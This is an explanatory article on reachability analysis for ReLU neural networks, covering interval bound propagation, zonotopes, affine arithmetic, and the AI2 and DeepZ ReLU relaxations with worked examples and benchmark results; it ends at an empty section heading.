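# Reachability analysis of ReLU neural networks with zonotopes and constrained zonotopes

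## What is the set of outputs a network can reach, and why is it approximated?

Reachability analysis of a neural network determines every output the network can produce from a given set of inputs. Engineers use it to prove properties of networks that advise aircraft or classify images, because testing finitely many inputs leaves infinitely many unchecked. For networks built from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, z), the exact set of outputs can be computed, but the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Many verification tools therefore compute a larger set that contains every reachable output and is easier to describe, such as a zonotope or a constrained zonotope. A zonotope is the image of a cube under an affine map, and a constrained zonotope adds linear constraints to the cube.

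### The network and the safety question

A feedforward ReLU network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases v, and applies the ReLU to every coordinate:

z = Wx + v, h = ReLU(z).

The vector h is the input to the next layer. Each coordinate is a neuron with input zᵢ and output hᵢ. A neuron is active when zᵢ is positive and inactive otherwise. The last layer often has no ReLU. Training fixes W and v before the analysis starts, so the whole network is one known function N.

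The analysis also needs a set X of inputs. For an image x⁰, a common choice is the set of all images x that differ from x⁰ by at most ε in each pixel, so |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. This set is a box with one dimension per pixel. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) defines the reachable set, usually written N(X), as the set of all outputs N(x) with x in X.

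A safety property specifies a set Y of acceptable outputs and holds exactly when N(X) ⊆ Y. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) uses this form for PyRAT, a verification tool developed at the French research agency CEA. In the image example, Y contains the outputs in which the class the network assigned to x⁰ still has the highest score. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One of their properties covers a distant, slow intruder, at least 55,948 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. For all such inputs, the score of the "clear of conflict" advisory must not exceed 1500.

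### An exact reachable set, worked by hand

A network with two inputs and three ReLUs is small enough to solve on paper:

- inputs x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1]
- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂)
- s = h₁ + h₂ + 0.5 and g = ReLU(s)

The input set is a square. Its corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) map to (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), so the possible values of z fill the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2.

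The ReLU step needs a case for each combination of signs. Where z₁ and z₂ are both positive, the ReLU changes nothing, so that quarter of the diamond remains the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Where only z₁ is positive, h₂ is zero and the quarter collapses onto the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0). Where only z₂ is positive, h₁ is zero and the quarter collapses onto the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2). Where neither is positive, the quarter collapses to the origin. The triangle already contains both segments and the origin, so it is the exact set of h.

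Over this triangle, h₁ + h₂ runs from 0 to 2, so s runs from 0.5 to 2.5. Since s is always positive, the last ReLU has no effect and g takes exactly the values in [0.5, 2.5].

### Why the exact set is expensive

Xiang and colleagues prove that the same case analysis works for every ReLU network. The inputs to a layer that produce a given pattern of active neurons satisfy some extra linear inequalities, so they form a polytope (a bounded region with flat sides) whenever the incoming set is one. On that polytope, the ReLU sets some coordinates to zero, which is a linear map, so the result is also a polytope. The exact reachable set is therefore a union of polytopes.

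The number of polytopes can grow exponentially. A layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ patterns, and each polytope that leaves one layer can split again in the next, so the worst-case counts multiply. For a random network with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons, the worst case is 2⁴⁹ polytopes, about 560 trillion. Xiang and colleagues found 1,250 when they tested such a network, because most patterns never occur. In the first layer, for example, seven planes can cut three-dimensional space into at most 64 pieces, so at most 64 of the 128 patterns are possible. Still, the count grew from 20 after the first layer to 1,250, and the computation took about 1,240 seconds on one core of a laptop processor for a network of only 49 hidden neurons.

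The safety question is probably hard to answer in general, even without listing all the pieces. A closely related question is whether some input in X leads to an output in a given set, where linear inequalities describe both sets. If the given set is the set of unacceptable outputs, a "yes" means that the property fails, so safety is the complement of this question. Katz and colleagues claimed that the question is NP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem. They translate 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values that satisfy a list of three-term clauses, into a network. Each clause becomes the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), where the terms have values 0 or 1. The expression equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if none is.

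Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, accepted the claim that the problem is NP-complete but found errors in the proof. Network inputs are real numbers, and the part of the construction meant to force each of them close to 0 or 1 allowed every value between 0 and 1. They replaced that part with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that a "yes" answer is quick to check. Once the linear piece on which each ReLU operates is given, the problem is a linear program (minimising a linear function under linear constraints), which can be solved in polynomial time. The reachability problem can therefore also be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound. Sälzer and Lange prove that it is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single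 output.

A low input dimension helps to some extent. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers (counting the output layer) and at most n neurons in each hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions on which it is a single affine function. Enumerating them is feasible for small d and ℓ but infeasible when the input is an image. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this enumeration is essentially optimal in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time.

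These are all worst-case results, and their proofs use networks with very particular weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding a little random noise to the weights does not remove the hard cases if an adversary can choose the starting network. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, on coefficients between −1 and 1, leaves the answer to his hard instances unchanged with overwhelming probability. Soltanalian makes no claim about typical trained networks, which can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each, where naive case splitting could produce 2³⁰⁰ subproblems, because their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search. However, *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018)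 reports that the same solver ran for more than five days on one property without an answer.

### What an over-approximation can prove

A method can instead compute an over-approximation of the reachable set N(X), which is a set R that contains all of N(X) and perhaps more. A method is sound if it always returns an over-approximation, and the result is tight if it contains little outside N(X).

If R lies inside the acceptable set Y, then so does N(X), and the property holds for every input in X. If part of R lies outside Y, the check is inconclusive, because the network may produce those outputs or the approximation may have added them. PyRAT returns "unknown" when its enclosure is too loose to decide. Disproving the property requires an input in X whose output lies outside Y. Sampling can find such an input, but it cannot prove that none exists.

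Sound methods usually treat the network one layer at a time. They start with a set S₀ that contains X and, for each layer fₖ, compute a set Sₖ that contains fₖ(Sₖ₋₁). If Sₖ₋₁ contains every vector the network can produce after k − 1 layers, then Sₖ contains every vector it can produce after k layers. Since S₀ contains X, it follows by induction that the last set contains N(X). A method therefore only needs a sound way to enclose the image of a set under one linear map and one ReLU step. However, Sₖ must also contain the images of any unreachable points in Sₖ₋₁, so approximation error can carry from one layer to the next.

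The argument assumes exact arithmetic, which computers do not use. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, warn that rounding alone can make a dangerous output look unreachable. PyRAT has a mode that rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which makes the result sound for the network as a mathematical function. But the software that runs the network also rounds, and the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), interval bounds are not, in general, sound for deployed networks. Claims of soundness therefore mostly apply to the network as a mathematical function.

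### Intervals, and what they discard

The simplest sound method keeps one interval per neuron. Suppose that the inputs of a layer satisfy a ≤ x ≤ b in every coordinate, and split W into W⁺, which holds its positive entries, and W⁻, which holds its negative ones. The bounds on z = Wx + v are

l = W⁺a + W⁻b + v and u = W⁺b + W⁻a + v.

Because the ReLU never decreases, it maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Propagating intervals through the network this way is called interval bound propagation. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) reports that computing all the bounds in a network takes only as much computation as four ordinary evaluations of it.

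In the small network above, both z₁ and z₂ get the interval [−2, 2], so h₁ and h₂ each get [0, 2]. Their sum plus 0.5 gives [0.5, 4.5] for s, and the last ReLU leaves that unchanged. The exact range of g is [0.5, 2.5], so the interval result is twice as wide.

| Property | Truth | Result from [0.5, 4.5] |
|---|---|---|
| g ≤ 5 | true | proved |
| g ≤ 3 | true | unknown |
| g ≤ 2 | false, since x = (1, 1) gives g = 2.5 | unknown |

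In the last two rows, intervals give the same answer for a true property and a false one, so a failed proof does not show that the property is false.

The value 4.5 would require h₁ and h₂ to both equal 2 at the same input. But h₁ reaches 2 only at x = (1, 1), where h₂ is 0. Each interval is correct and as narrow as possible for its own neuron, but the method discards the fact that z₁ and z₂ depend on the same two inputs.

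Wang and colleagues call this the dependency problem and illustrate it with a network that computes a steering angle. The inputs are x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], the hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. Interval arithmetic bounds the hidden neurons by [11, 27] and [5, 11], and the output by [0, 22]. The output is actually x + 2y, with range [6, 16], so the angle always stays below 20, but the interval bounds are too loose to prove it. Both hidden neurons are always positive, so the ReLUs change nothing and all the error comes from the linear layers.

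Interval analysis replaces a tilted set with a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) calls the resulting loss of precision the wrapping effect. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the extreme case of a network whose two outputs are always equal. For inputs between 0 and 1, the reachable set is a diagonal line, but interval analysis returns the full unit square.

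In the running network, interval analysis replaces the diamond with the box [−2, 2]², which has twice the area. It adds no further error after that, because the ReLU maps the box exactly onto the square [0, 2]², and the range of s over that square is exactly 0.5 to 4.5. All of the loss happens at the first linear layer, before any ReLU. A method that could store the diamond itself, which is a zonotope, would avoid this loss.

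## What is a zonotope, and why do linear layers lose no precision?

A zonotope can represent the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2 from the running network, which interval analysis could not do. It needs only six numbers, two for the centre and two for each of two generators.

### Centre, generators and factors

A zonotope in n dimensions has a centre c, which is a vector with n entries, and a matrix G with n rows and p columns. It contains all points of the form

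c + Gξ, with ξ in [−1, 1]ᵖ.

Each column gⱼ of G is a generator, and the number ξⱼ that multiplies it is a factor. The factors vary independently between −1 and 1. The zonotope contains every point that can be reached from the centre by moving along each generator, forwards or backwards, by at most its full length. Since ξ ranges over a p-dimensional cube, *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) describes a zonotope as the "shadow" of a hypercube.

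Most input sets in verification are boxes, and every box is a zonotope. If xᵢ lies between aᵢ and bᵢ, the centre has entries (aᵢ + bᵢ)/2, and each coordinate gets one generator of length (bᵢ − aᵢ)/2 along its own axis. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues apply this to images in which every pixel above a brightness of 0.915 may take any value up to full brightness. One image of a handwritten 8 has 84 such pixels, which gives more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ possible images in 64-bit arithmetic. A single zonotope with 84 generators describes them all.

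Generators need not be parallel to the axes. For example, if all pixels of an image brighten by the same amount, the possible images form a line segment, which can be described by one generator with a nonzero entry for every pixel. Lemesle and colleagues know of no general way to construct a zonotope directly from an input set of arbitrary shape, but one can always enclose the set in a box first.

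The definition can also be read one row at a time:

xᵢ = cᵢ + Gᵢ₁ξ₁ + … + Gᵢₚξₚ.

Such an expression is an affine form. In a neural network there is one for each neuron, and all the neurons in a layer share the same factors. Comba and Stolfi (1993), in *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics*, give this example:

x = 10 + 2ξ₁ + ξ₂ − ξ₄ and y = 20 − 3ξ₁ + ξ₃ + 4ξ₄.

Here x lies in [6, 14] and y lies in [12, 28]. But ξ₁ and ξ₄ appear in both expressions with opposite signs, so x tends to be small when y is large. The possible pairs (x, y) fill an octagon with half the area of the rectangle [6, 14] × [12, 28]. The sum x + y is 30 − ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ + 3ξ₄, which lies in [24, 36], whereas adding the two intervals gives [18, 42].

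### The image of a zonotope under a linear layer

Applying a linear layer to a point x = c + Gξ of the zonotope gives

W(c + Gξ) + v = (Wc + v) + (WG)ξ.

As ξ runs over the cube, the left side gives exactly the images of the points in the original zonotope, and the right side gives every point of the zonotope with centre Wc + v and generator matrix WG. The two sets are therefore equal for any matrix W.

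The equation also holds for each ξ separately, so the factors that produce an input x also produce its image z. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) states the result in this stronger form, that the layer still maps the remaining set exactly if some factors are fixed at any values. Intervals don't link a layer's inputs to its outputs in this way.

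In the running network, the input square has centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), so ξ₁ = x₁ and ξ₂ = x₂. The first layer has no bias, and W has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The centre stays at (0, 0), and the generators become (1, 1) and (1, −1):

z₁ = ξ₁ + ξ₂ and z₂ = ξ₁ − ξ₂.

Setting each factor to −1 or 1 gives the four corners of the diamond, so the zonotope is the exact set of values of z. Athavale and colleagues use the same W with inputs between 0 and 1. That moves the centre to (1, 0) and halves the generators, so z₁ lies in [0, 2] and z₂ in [−1, 1].

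The steering network of Wang and colleagues shows what happens over two linear layers. Its inputs are x = 5 + ξ₁ and y = 3 + 2ξ₂, and its hidden neurons are

2x + 3y = 19 + 2ξ₁ + 6ξ₂ and x + y = 8 + ξ₁ + 2ξ₂.

The ReLUs have no effect here, so the output is the difference, 11 + ξ₁ + 4ξ₂. This gives the exact range [6, 16], where interval analysis gave [0, 22].

### Convolution, pooling and skip connections

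A convolutional layer slides a small filter of weights over an image. Before the ReLU, each output is a weighted sum of a few pixels plus a bias, so the layer has the form Wx + v. Gehr and colleagues write out W for a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 0, −1 and 2 on a 4 × 4 image. The filter has nine positions and the image has 16 pixels, so W is 9 × 16. Its first row has the four weights in columns 1, 2, 5 and 6, which correspond to the top-left block of the image, and zeros elsewhere. The other rows contain the same weights in shifted positions.

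Average pooling replaces each block of pixels with its mean. For a 2 × 2 block, the corresponding row of W has four entries of ¼, so this layer is exact as well. A program can run the layer normally on the centre and without the bias on each generator, instead of building these large matrices.

Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each block, is not an affine function. PyRAT rewrites max(a, b) as ReLU(a − b) + b, so only the ReLU needs approximation.

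Some networks have skip connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. Both outputs depend on the same inputs, so their affine forms share factors, and the correct sum adds the coefficients of each factor. Comba and Stolfi show why this matters with x − x, which is exactly zero in affine arithmetic but an interval twice as wide as x in interval arithmetic.

The Minkowski sum combines two sets that vary independently. It is the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from the other. For zonotopes with centres c and d and generator matrices G and H, *On Computing the Minkowski Difference of Zonotopes* (Althoff, 2015) gives the sum as the zonotope with centre c + d and generator matrix [G H], which joins the two lists of generators. For example, adding the box [−0.5, 0.5]² to the diamond produces an octagon with generators (1, 1), (1, −1), (0.5, 0)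 and (0, 0.5). The ReLU step uses this operation to add its approximation error.

All of these results assume exact arithmetic. In floating point, rounding outward keeps interval bounds sound, but Comba and Stolfi point out that neither rounding direction is safe for the coefficients of an affine form, because each coefficient also describes how one quantity depends on others. They instead bound the rounding errors and add the total as the coefficient of a new factor. A sound floating-point implementation therefore adds a little width even in a linear layer.

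### Exact bounds without an optimiser

Suppose that a verifier needs the largest value of a linear function aᵀx over a zonotope. Substituting x = c + Gξ gives

aᵀx = aᵀc + (aᵀg₁)ξ₁ + … + (aᵀgₚ)ξₚ.

Each factor appears in only one term and can vary freely, so every term can reach its maximum at the same time. The best choice is ξⱼ = 1 where aᵀgⱼ is positive and ξⱼ = −1 where it is negative. The maximum is therefore

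aᵀc + |aᵀg₁| + … + |aᵀgₚ|,

and subtracting the absolute values instead of adding them gives the minimum.

If a selects a single coordinate, the formula gives the interval hull, which is the smallest box that contains the zonotope:

lᵢ = cᵢ − Σⱼ|Gᵢⱼ| and uᵢ = cᵢ + Σⱼ|Gᵢⱼ|.

For the diamond, this gives [−2, 2] for both z₁ and z₂, the same as interval analysis. The two methods always agree on the individual neurons of the first linear layer when the input is a box. They can differ when a later step combines neurons. For a = (1, 1), the products with the generators are 2 and 0, so z₁ + z₂ is at most 2, while the interval box [−2, 2]² allows values up to 4.

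The formula uses the generators directly, and there can be far fewer of them than the zonotope has flat sides. For p generators in n dimensions, with no degenerate arrangements, Althoff gives the number of sides as 2·C(p, n − 1), where C(p, n − 1) is the number of ways to choose n − 1 of the generators. A zonotope with 20 generators in ten dimensions can therefore have 335,920 sides, but its centre and generators are described by 210 numbers. Finding an exact maximum takes 21 inner products, one for the centre and one for each generator.

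Koller and colleagues also use the factor values that give the worst output. Because the input and output zonotopes share factors, these values determine an input. The verifier runs the real network on this input, and if the output is unsafe, the input is a counterexample. If the network has only linear layers, this input is the worst one. Once ReLU approximations have added further factors, it is only a promising candidate.

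### Checking that one class beats another

A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so a robustness proof has to compare outputs with each other. Lemesle and colleagues give an example with two outputs and the property y₀ ≤ y₁:

y₀ = 3ξ₀ + 2ξ₁ − 2 and y₁ = ξ₀ + 2ξ₁.

The interval hull is [−7, 3] for y₀ and [−3, 3] for y₁. These intervals overlap, so they cannot prove the property. But y₀ reaches 3 only when both factors are 1, and y₁ reaches −3 only when both are −1, so the two values never occur together.

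Subtracting the affine forms gives

y₀ − y₁ = 2ξ₀ − 2,

which lies in [−4, 0]. The difference is never positive, so the property holds. The factor ξ₁ has the same coefficient in both outputs and cancels. At ξ₀ = 1 the two forms are equal, so this zonotope does not prove the strict inequality y₀ < y₁.

To prove that class i scores higher than every other class, a verifier checks that the maximum of yⱼ − yᵢ is negative for each other class j, which takes nine maxima for ten classes. PyRAT computes these differences by adding a linear layer to the end of the network, which loses no precision.

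Each of these checks tests one linear inequality, and its result is exact for the zonotope. If several inequalities together define the unsafe set, Koller and colleagues test them one at a time. Finding one inequality that no point of the zonotope satisfies proves safety. However, the test fails to prove safety when the zonotope avoids the unsafe set but contains, for each inequality, some point that satisfies it.

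### Origins before neural networks

Comba and Stolfi developed affine arithmetic for computer graphics, where programs need guaranteed bounds for tasks such as finding where a ray meets a surface. One of their examples is x(10 − x) for x in [4, 6]. The true range is [24, 25]. Interval arithmetic gives [16, 36], while their simplest multiplication rule for affine forms gives [24, 26]. Multiplication is not affine, so the rule replaces the nonlinear part with a term in a new factor.

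Control engineers use zonotopes to bound the future states of physical systems. In a linear system with disturbances, each time step applies an affine map to the set of states and then adds the set of possible disturbances. Both operations are exact for zonotopes. Althoff credits Kühn with first showing that zonotopes offer a good balance of accuracy and efficiency for linear systems. In 2005, Girard extended the approach to uncertain inputs and continuous time.

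Zonotopes entered program analysis as an abstract domain, which is a family of sets with rules for how each program instruction changes them. *The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+* (Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, 2009) implements a zonotope domain in the open-source library APRON and tests it on a digital filter that computes each output from recent inputs and its own last two outputs. The filter's output provably stays within about [−1.09, 2.75]. Interval bounds on the output grew without limit, while zonotope bounds followed the exact range closely when the analysis went one iteration at a time. Goubault and Putot (2009) report that FLUCTUAT, an industrial program analyser, uses an early version of the domain. Gehr and colleagues later used APRON's zonotopes in their neural network verifier.

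### Shapes that zonotopes cannot represent

Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, because if c + Gξ belongs to it, so does c − Gξ. In two dimensions, every convex polygon with this symmetry is a zonotope, including the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1. In higher dimensions, every face must also be centrally symmetric, as Althoff notes. The octahedron |x₁| + |x₂| + |x₃| ≤ 1 is symmetric about the origin, but its faces are triangles, so it is not a zonotope.

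The intersection of a zonotope with another set is usually not a zonotope. For example, the part of the diamond with z₁ ≥ 0 is a triangle with corners (0, 2), (0, −2) and (2, 0). Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010) note in *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* that such an intersection may not have a smallest enclosing zonotope, meaning one contained in all the others. This triangle has none. The full diamond and the parallelogram with corners (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, −4) and (2, 0) are both zonotopes that contain the triangle, and their intersection is exactly the triangle. A smallest enclosing zonotope would have to lie inside both, so it would be the triangle itself, which is not a zonotope.

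Unions have a similar problem, because a zonotope is convex and cannot represent two separate pieces without including the space between them. Program analysers must handle this whenever two branches of a program meet, and Taylor1+ has a rule for it. Suppose a variable equals 3 + ξ₁ + 2ξ₂ after one branch, with range [0, 6], and 1 − 2ξ₁ + ξ₂ after the other, with range [−2, 4]. For each factor, the rule takes the interval between the two coefficients and keeps the value closest to zero, which is 0 for ξ₁ and 1 for ξ₂. A new factor η, also between −1 and 1, covers the rest, giving 2 + ξ₂ + 3η. This has the correct combined range, [−2, 6], but loses the dependence on ξ₁. An analysis of a loop has to merge states from different iterations in this way, and for the complete filter loop the best bounds from Taylor1+ were [−5.40, 7.07], about three times as wide as the true range.

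A ReLU layer involves both operations because it cuts the set where a neuron's input is zero, maps each piece differently and unites the results. In the running network, the resulting triangle has no centre of symmetry, so any zonotope that contains it also contains points the network cannot reach.

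## How is a ReLU applied to a zonotope?

AI2 and DeepZ, both from ETH Zurich and published in 2018, enclose the image of a zonotope under a ReLU layer in different ways. AI2 cuts the zonotope where a neuron's input is zero, applies the ReLU to each part and joins the results. DeepZ, its successor, encloses the graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines, using one short formula and one new factor per neuron.

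### Stable and unstable neurons

A verifier treats each neuron according to the bounds l and u of its input z, which the interval hull provides. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing and the neuron keeps its affine form. If u ≤ 0, the output is zero for every input, so the neuron's centre and coefficients all become zero. Both results are exact for every choice of the factors, so the neuron's relation to the other neurons also stays correct.

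A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable. Its output equals z for some values of the factors and 0 for others, so no affine form in the same factors can represent it exactly. Only unstable neurons need an approximation. In the variant of the running network that Athavale and colleagues use, z₁ passes through unchanged because its range is [0, 2], while z₂ is unstable because its range is [−1, 1].

The bounds l and u apply to the zonotope, which after the first ReLU layer may contain points that the network cannot reach. A neuron can therefore be classified as unstable even though its actual input never changes sign. This makes the analysis less precise, but it remains sound.

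### Cutting and joining in AI2

AI2 applies the ReLU to the neurons of a layer one at a time. For neuron i, it intersects the zonotope separately with the half-spaces zᵢ ≥ 0 and zᵢ < 0. It leaves the first part unchanged, sets coordinate i of the second part to zero, and encloses both results in a single zonotope. The exact intersections and union are usually not zonotopes, so enclosing them in zonotopes can add points at both steps.

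Gehr and colleagues illustrate the method with a layer of two neurons:

z₁ = 0.5ξ₁ + ξ₂ − 0.5ξ₃ and z₂ = 2 + 0.5ξ₁ + 0.5ξ₃.

Here z₁ lies in [−2, 2] and z₂ in [1, 3], so only the first neuron is unstable. The enclosure of the part with z₁ ≥ 0 keeps the same affine forms but shrinks the range of ξ₂ from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. The enclosure of the part with z₁ < 0 shrinks it to [−1, 0] instead. Each half of the original zonotope has area 3, and each enclosure has area 4. In the negative part, the ReLU sets the first coordinate to zero, which leaves the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3). This segment lies inside the other enclosure, so the join adds nothing in this example.

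The enclosure is tight enough to prove h₁ ≤ h₂ for every input. However, it extends to h₁ = −1, so it cannot prove h₁ ≥ 0, even though this is true of any ReLU output.

When neither part contains the other, the join has to cover the gap between them. AI2 can postpone joining by keeping up to N zonotopes at once. When there are more than N, it repeatedly joins the two whose bounding boxes have the closest centres until N remain.

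Gehr and colleagues tested the system on a network for handwritten digits with nine layers of 200 neurons. They took ten images and six brightness thresholds, which gave 60 brightening properties of the kind described earlier. On this network, AI2 proved:

| Representation | Properties proved, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 11 |
| One zonotope | 43 |
| Up to 64 zonotopes | 45 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from replacing intervals with zonotopes. The exact solver Reluplex found counterexamples to some of the 60 properties, so the 15 that remained unproved are not all failures of the method. On a network of the same shape for small colour photographs, intervals proved 25 properties and zonotopes proved 35, a smaller difference.

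Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020), in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, later returned to cutting the zonotope but did not join the pieces. They enclose the part in each quadrant separately and pass all the enclosures to the next layer. One of their examples has centre (6, 1) and generators (3, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 0.5), so the second coordinate runs from −2.5 to 4.5. The second coordinate can be nonnegative only if ξ₂ ≥ −0.5. Restricting ξ₂ to [−0.5, 1] gives an enclosure of the upper part whose second coordinate goes down to −1 instead of −2.5. The lower part needs ξ₂ ≤ −1/6, and the ReLU flattens it to a segment on which the first coordinate runs from 1 to 8⅔. This segment is exact. Kopetzki and Günnemann state that their sets are always subsets of AI2's. The number of zonotopes can double with every unstable neuron, so they also describe a version that limits it.

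### Two parallel lines

*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, presents DeepZ as an alternative to AI2's join, which the paper describes as slow and imprecise. DeepZ replaces the ReLU of an unstable neuron with a linear function of z plus a bounded error, without cutting the zonotope.

To derive the formula, choose a slope λ between 0 and 1 and consider the difference ReLU(z) − λz for z in [l, u]. For negative z, the difference is −λz, and for positive z it is (1 − λ)z. It is therefore never negative, it is zero at z = 0, and it grows towards both ends of the interval. At z = l it equals −λl, and at z = u it equals (1 − λ)u. If d is the larger of these two values, then

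λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λz + d.

Together with the vertical lines z = l and z = u, the two bounds form a parallelogram that contains the graph of the ReLU. This is the parallelogram relaxation. Its area is d(u − l), and the formula depends on which of the two values is larger:

- A₁(λ) = (1 − λ)·u·(u − l) for 0 ≤ λ ≤ u/(u − l)
- A₂(λ) = λ·(−l)·(u − l) for u/(u − l) ≤ λ ≤ 1

A₁ decreases as λ grows and A₂ increases, so the area is least where the two ranges meet, at

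λ = u/(u − l).

With the best slope, the area is −ul, and the upper line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u), the two ends of the graph. A slope below 0 gives a wider gap than λ = 0, and a slope above 1 gives a wider gap than λ = 1, so no other pair of parallel lines does better. *PaRoT* (2020) generalises this to every convex or concave activation function, for which the parallelogram of least area always has the slope of the chord between the two ends of the graph.

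To express the enclosure as a zonotope, DeepZ takes the line halfway between the two bounds and adds a new factor η, which ranges over [−1, 1] and covers the distance to either side:

h = λz + μ + μη, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The verifier multiplies the neuron's row in the centre and generators by λ and adds μ to its centre. It then appends a new generator with μ in that neuron's row and zeros elsewhere. The work per neuron grows linearly with the number of factors. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* gives the example z = ξ, where l = −1, u = 1, λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, so h = 0.5ξ + 0.25 + 0.25η.

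The vertical gap between the lines is 2μ = −ul/(u − l), which is less than the smaller of u and −l. A barely unstable neuron therefore adds little error. For example, if l = −0.1 and u = 3, then λ is about 0.97 and μ is about 0.05. For a given width u − l, the gap is largest when the interval is centred on zero, as it is for both neurons in the running network.

### Why the result contains every output

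For soundness, the zonotope must contain the whole vector h, but the parallelogram only guarantees that each neuron individually lies inside its enclosure.

Take any point z of the incoming zonotope and the factor values ξ that produce it. For each unstable neuron i, ReLU(zᵢ) lies between the two lines at zᵢ, so some value ηᵢ in [−1, 1] satisfies

ReLU(zᵢ) = λᵢzᵢ + μᵢ + μᵢηᵢ.

Since each unstable neuron has its own new factor, all of these values can be chosen together. The old factors ξ keep their values, so the outputs of the stable neurons are also correct. Together, the old and new factor values produce exactly ReLU(z), so the new zonotope contains it.

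The argument fails if two neurons share one new factor. In the running network, the input z = (2, 0) gives the outputs h = (2, 0), which require η₁ = 1 for the first neuron and η₂ = −1 for the second, so a single shared factor cannot produce both outputs.

Separate factors also explain why the enclosure is loose. The true errors of two neurons both depend on the same inputs, but the zonotope lets η₁ and η₂ vary independently. In AI2's two-neuron example, DeepZ's formula gives

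h₁ = 0.5z₁ + 0.5 + 0.5η,

and the largest value of h₁ − h₂ over the resulting zonotope is 0.5. DeepZ therefore cannot prove h₁ ≤ h₂ there, although AI2's cut can, and no other slope brings the maximum below 0.5. In this small case, cutting is more precise than the parallelogram.

### How DeepZ performed

In larger tests the order was reversed. Singh and colleagues compared DeepZ with AI2 on a digit network with 610 hidden neurons, using 100 test images and allowing every pixel to change by up to ε. DeepZ was faster and proved significantly more images robust. It was also up to 2.5 times faster than Fast-Lin, a verifier that computes linear bounds on the outputs, with the same precision. DeepZ's running time increased with ε, because wider inputs make more neurons unstable and each unstable neuron adds a factor to the zonotope.

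*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) proves that the interval hull of DeepZ's zonotope at each layer is exactly the box that a method by Kolter and Wong computes through the dual of an optimisation problem, without using zonotopes. The two methods therefore give the same bounds for single neurons.

DeepZ's best-known result is for a convolutional digit network with 88,500 hidden neurons. It proved robustness for 97% of the images at ε = 0.1, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, in 133 seconds on average. However, this network had gone through DiffAI, a training method that makes networks easier to certify. Other networks trained in the same way gave more varied results:

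| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% |
| Digits | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% |
| Digits | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% |
| Digits | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% |
| Colour photographs | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% |

Network size is thus a poor predictor of whether a proof will succeed. The allowed change, the images and the training matter at least as much.

Lemesle and colleagues still use this formula in PyRAT, as do Athavale and colleagues in their 2026 verifier. Later work has mostly kept it while adding a second set of bounds, choosing other slopes or treating several neurons together.

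### Sigmoid and tanh

Older networks often use the sigmoid or tanh functions, which are smooth and S-shaped, so every neuron needs a new factor unless its input is constant. For these functions DeepZ uses the smaller of the slopes at l and u, which gives the least area among parallelograms whose output range is exactly [f(l), f(u)]. PyRAT instead uses the slope of the chord and computes how far the function rises above and falls below the chord, as does *From Points to Sets* (2026) for tanh. The chord preserves more of the dependence on the input. For tanh on [−2, 2], its slope is 0.48 with an error term of ±0.28, while DeepZ's slope is about 0.07 with an error term of ±0.82. But DeepZ gives better bounds on the single neuron, because its output stays within the true range of ±0.96, while the chord enclosure extends to ±1.25, beyond any value tanh can take.

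### The first ReLU layer of the running network

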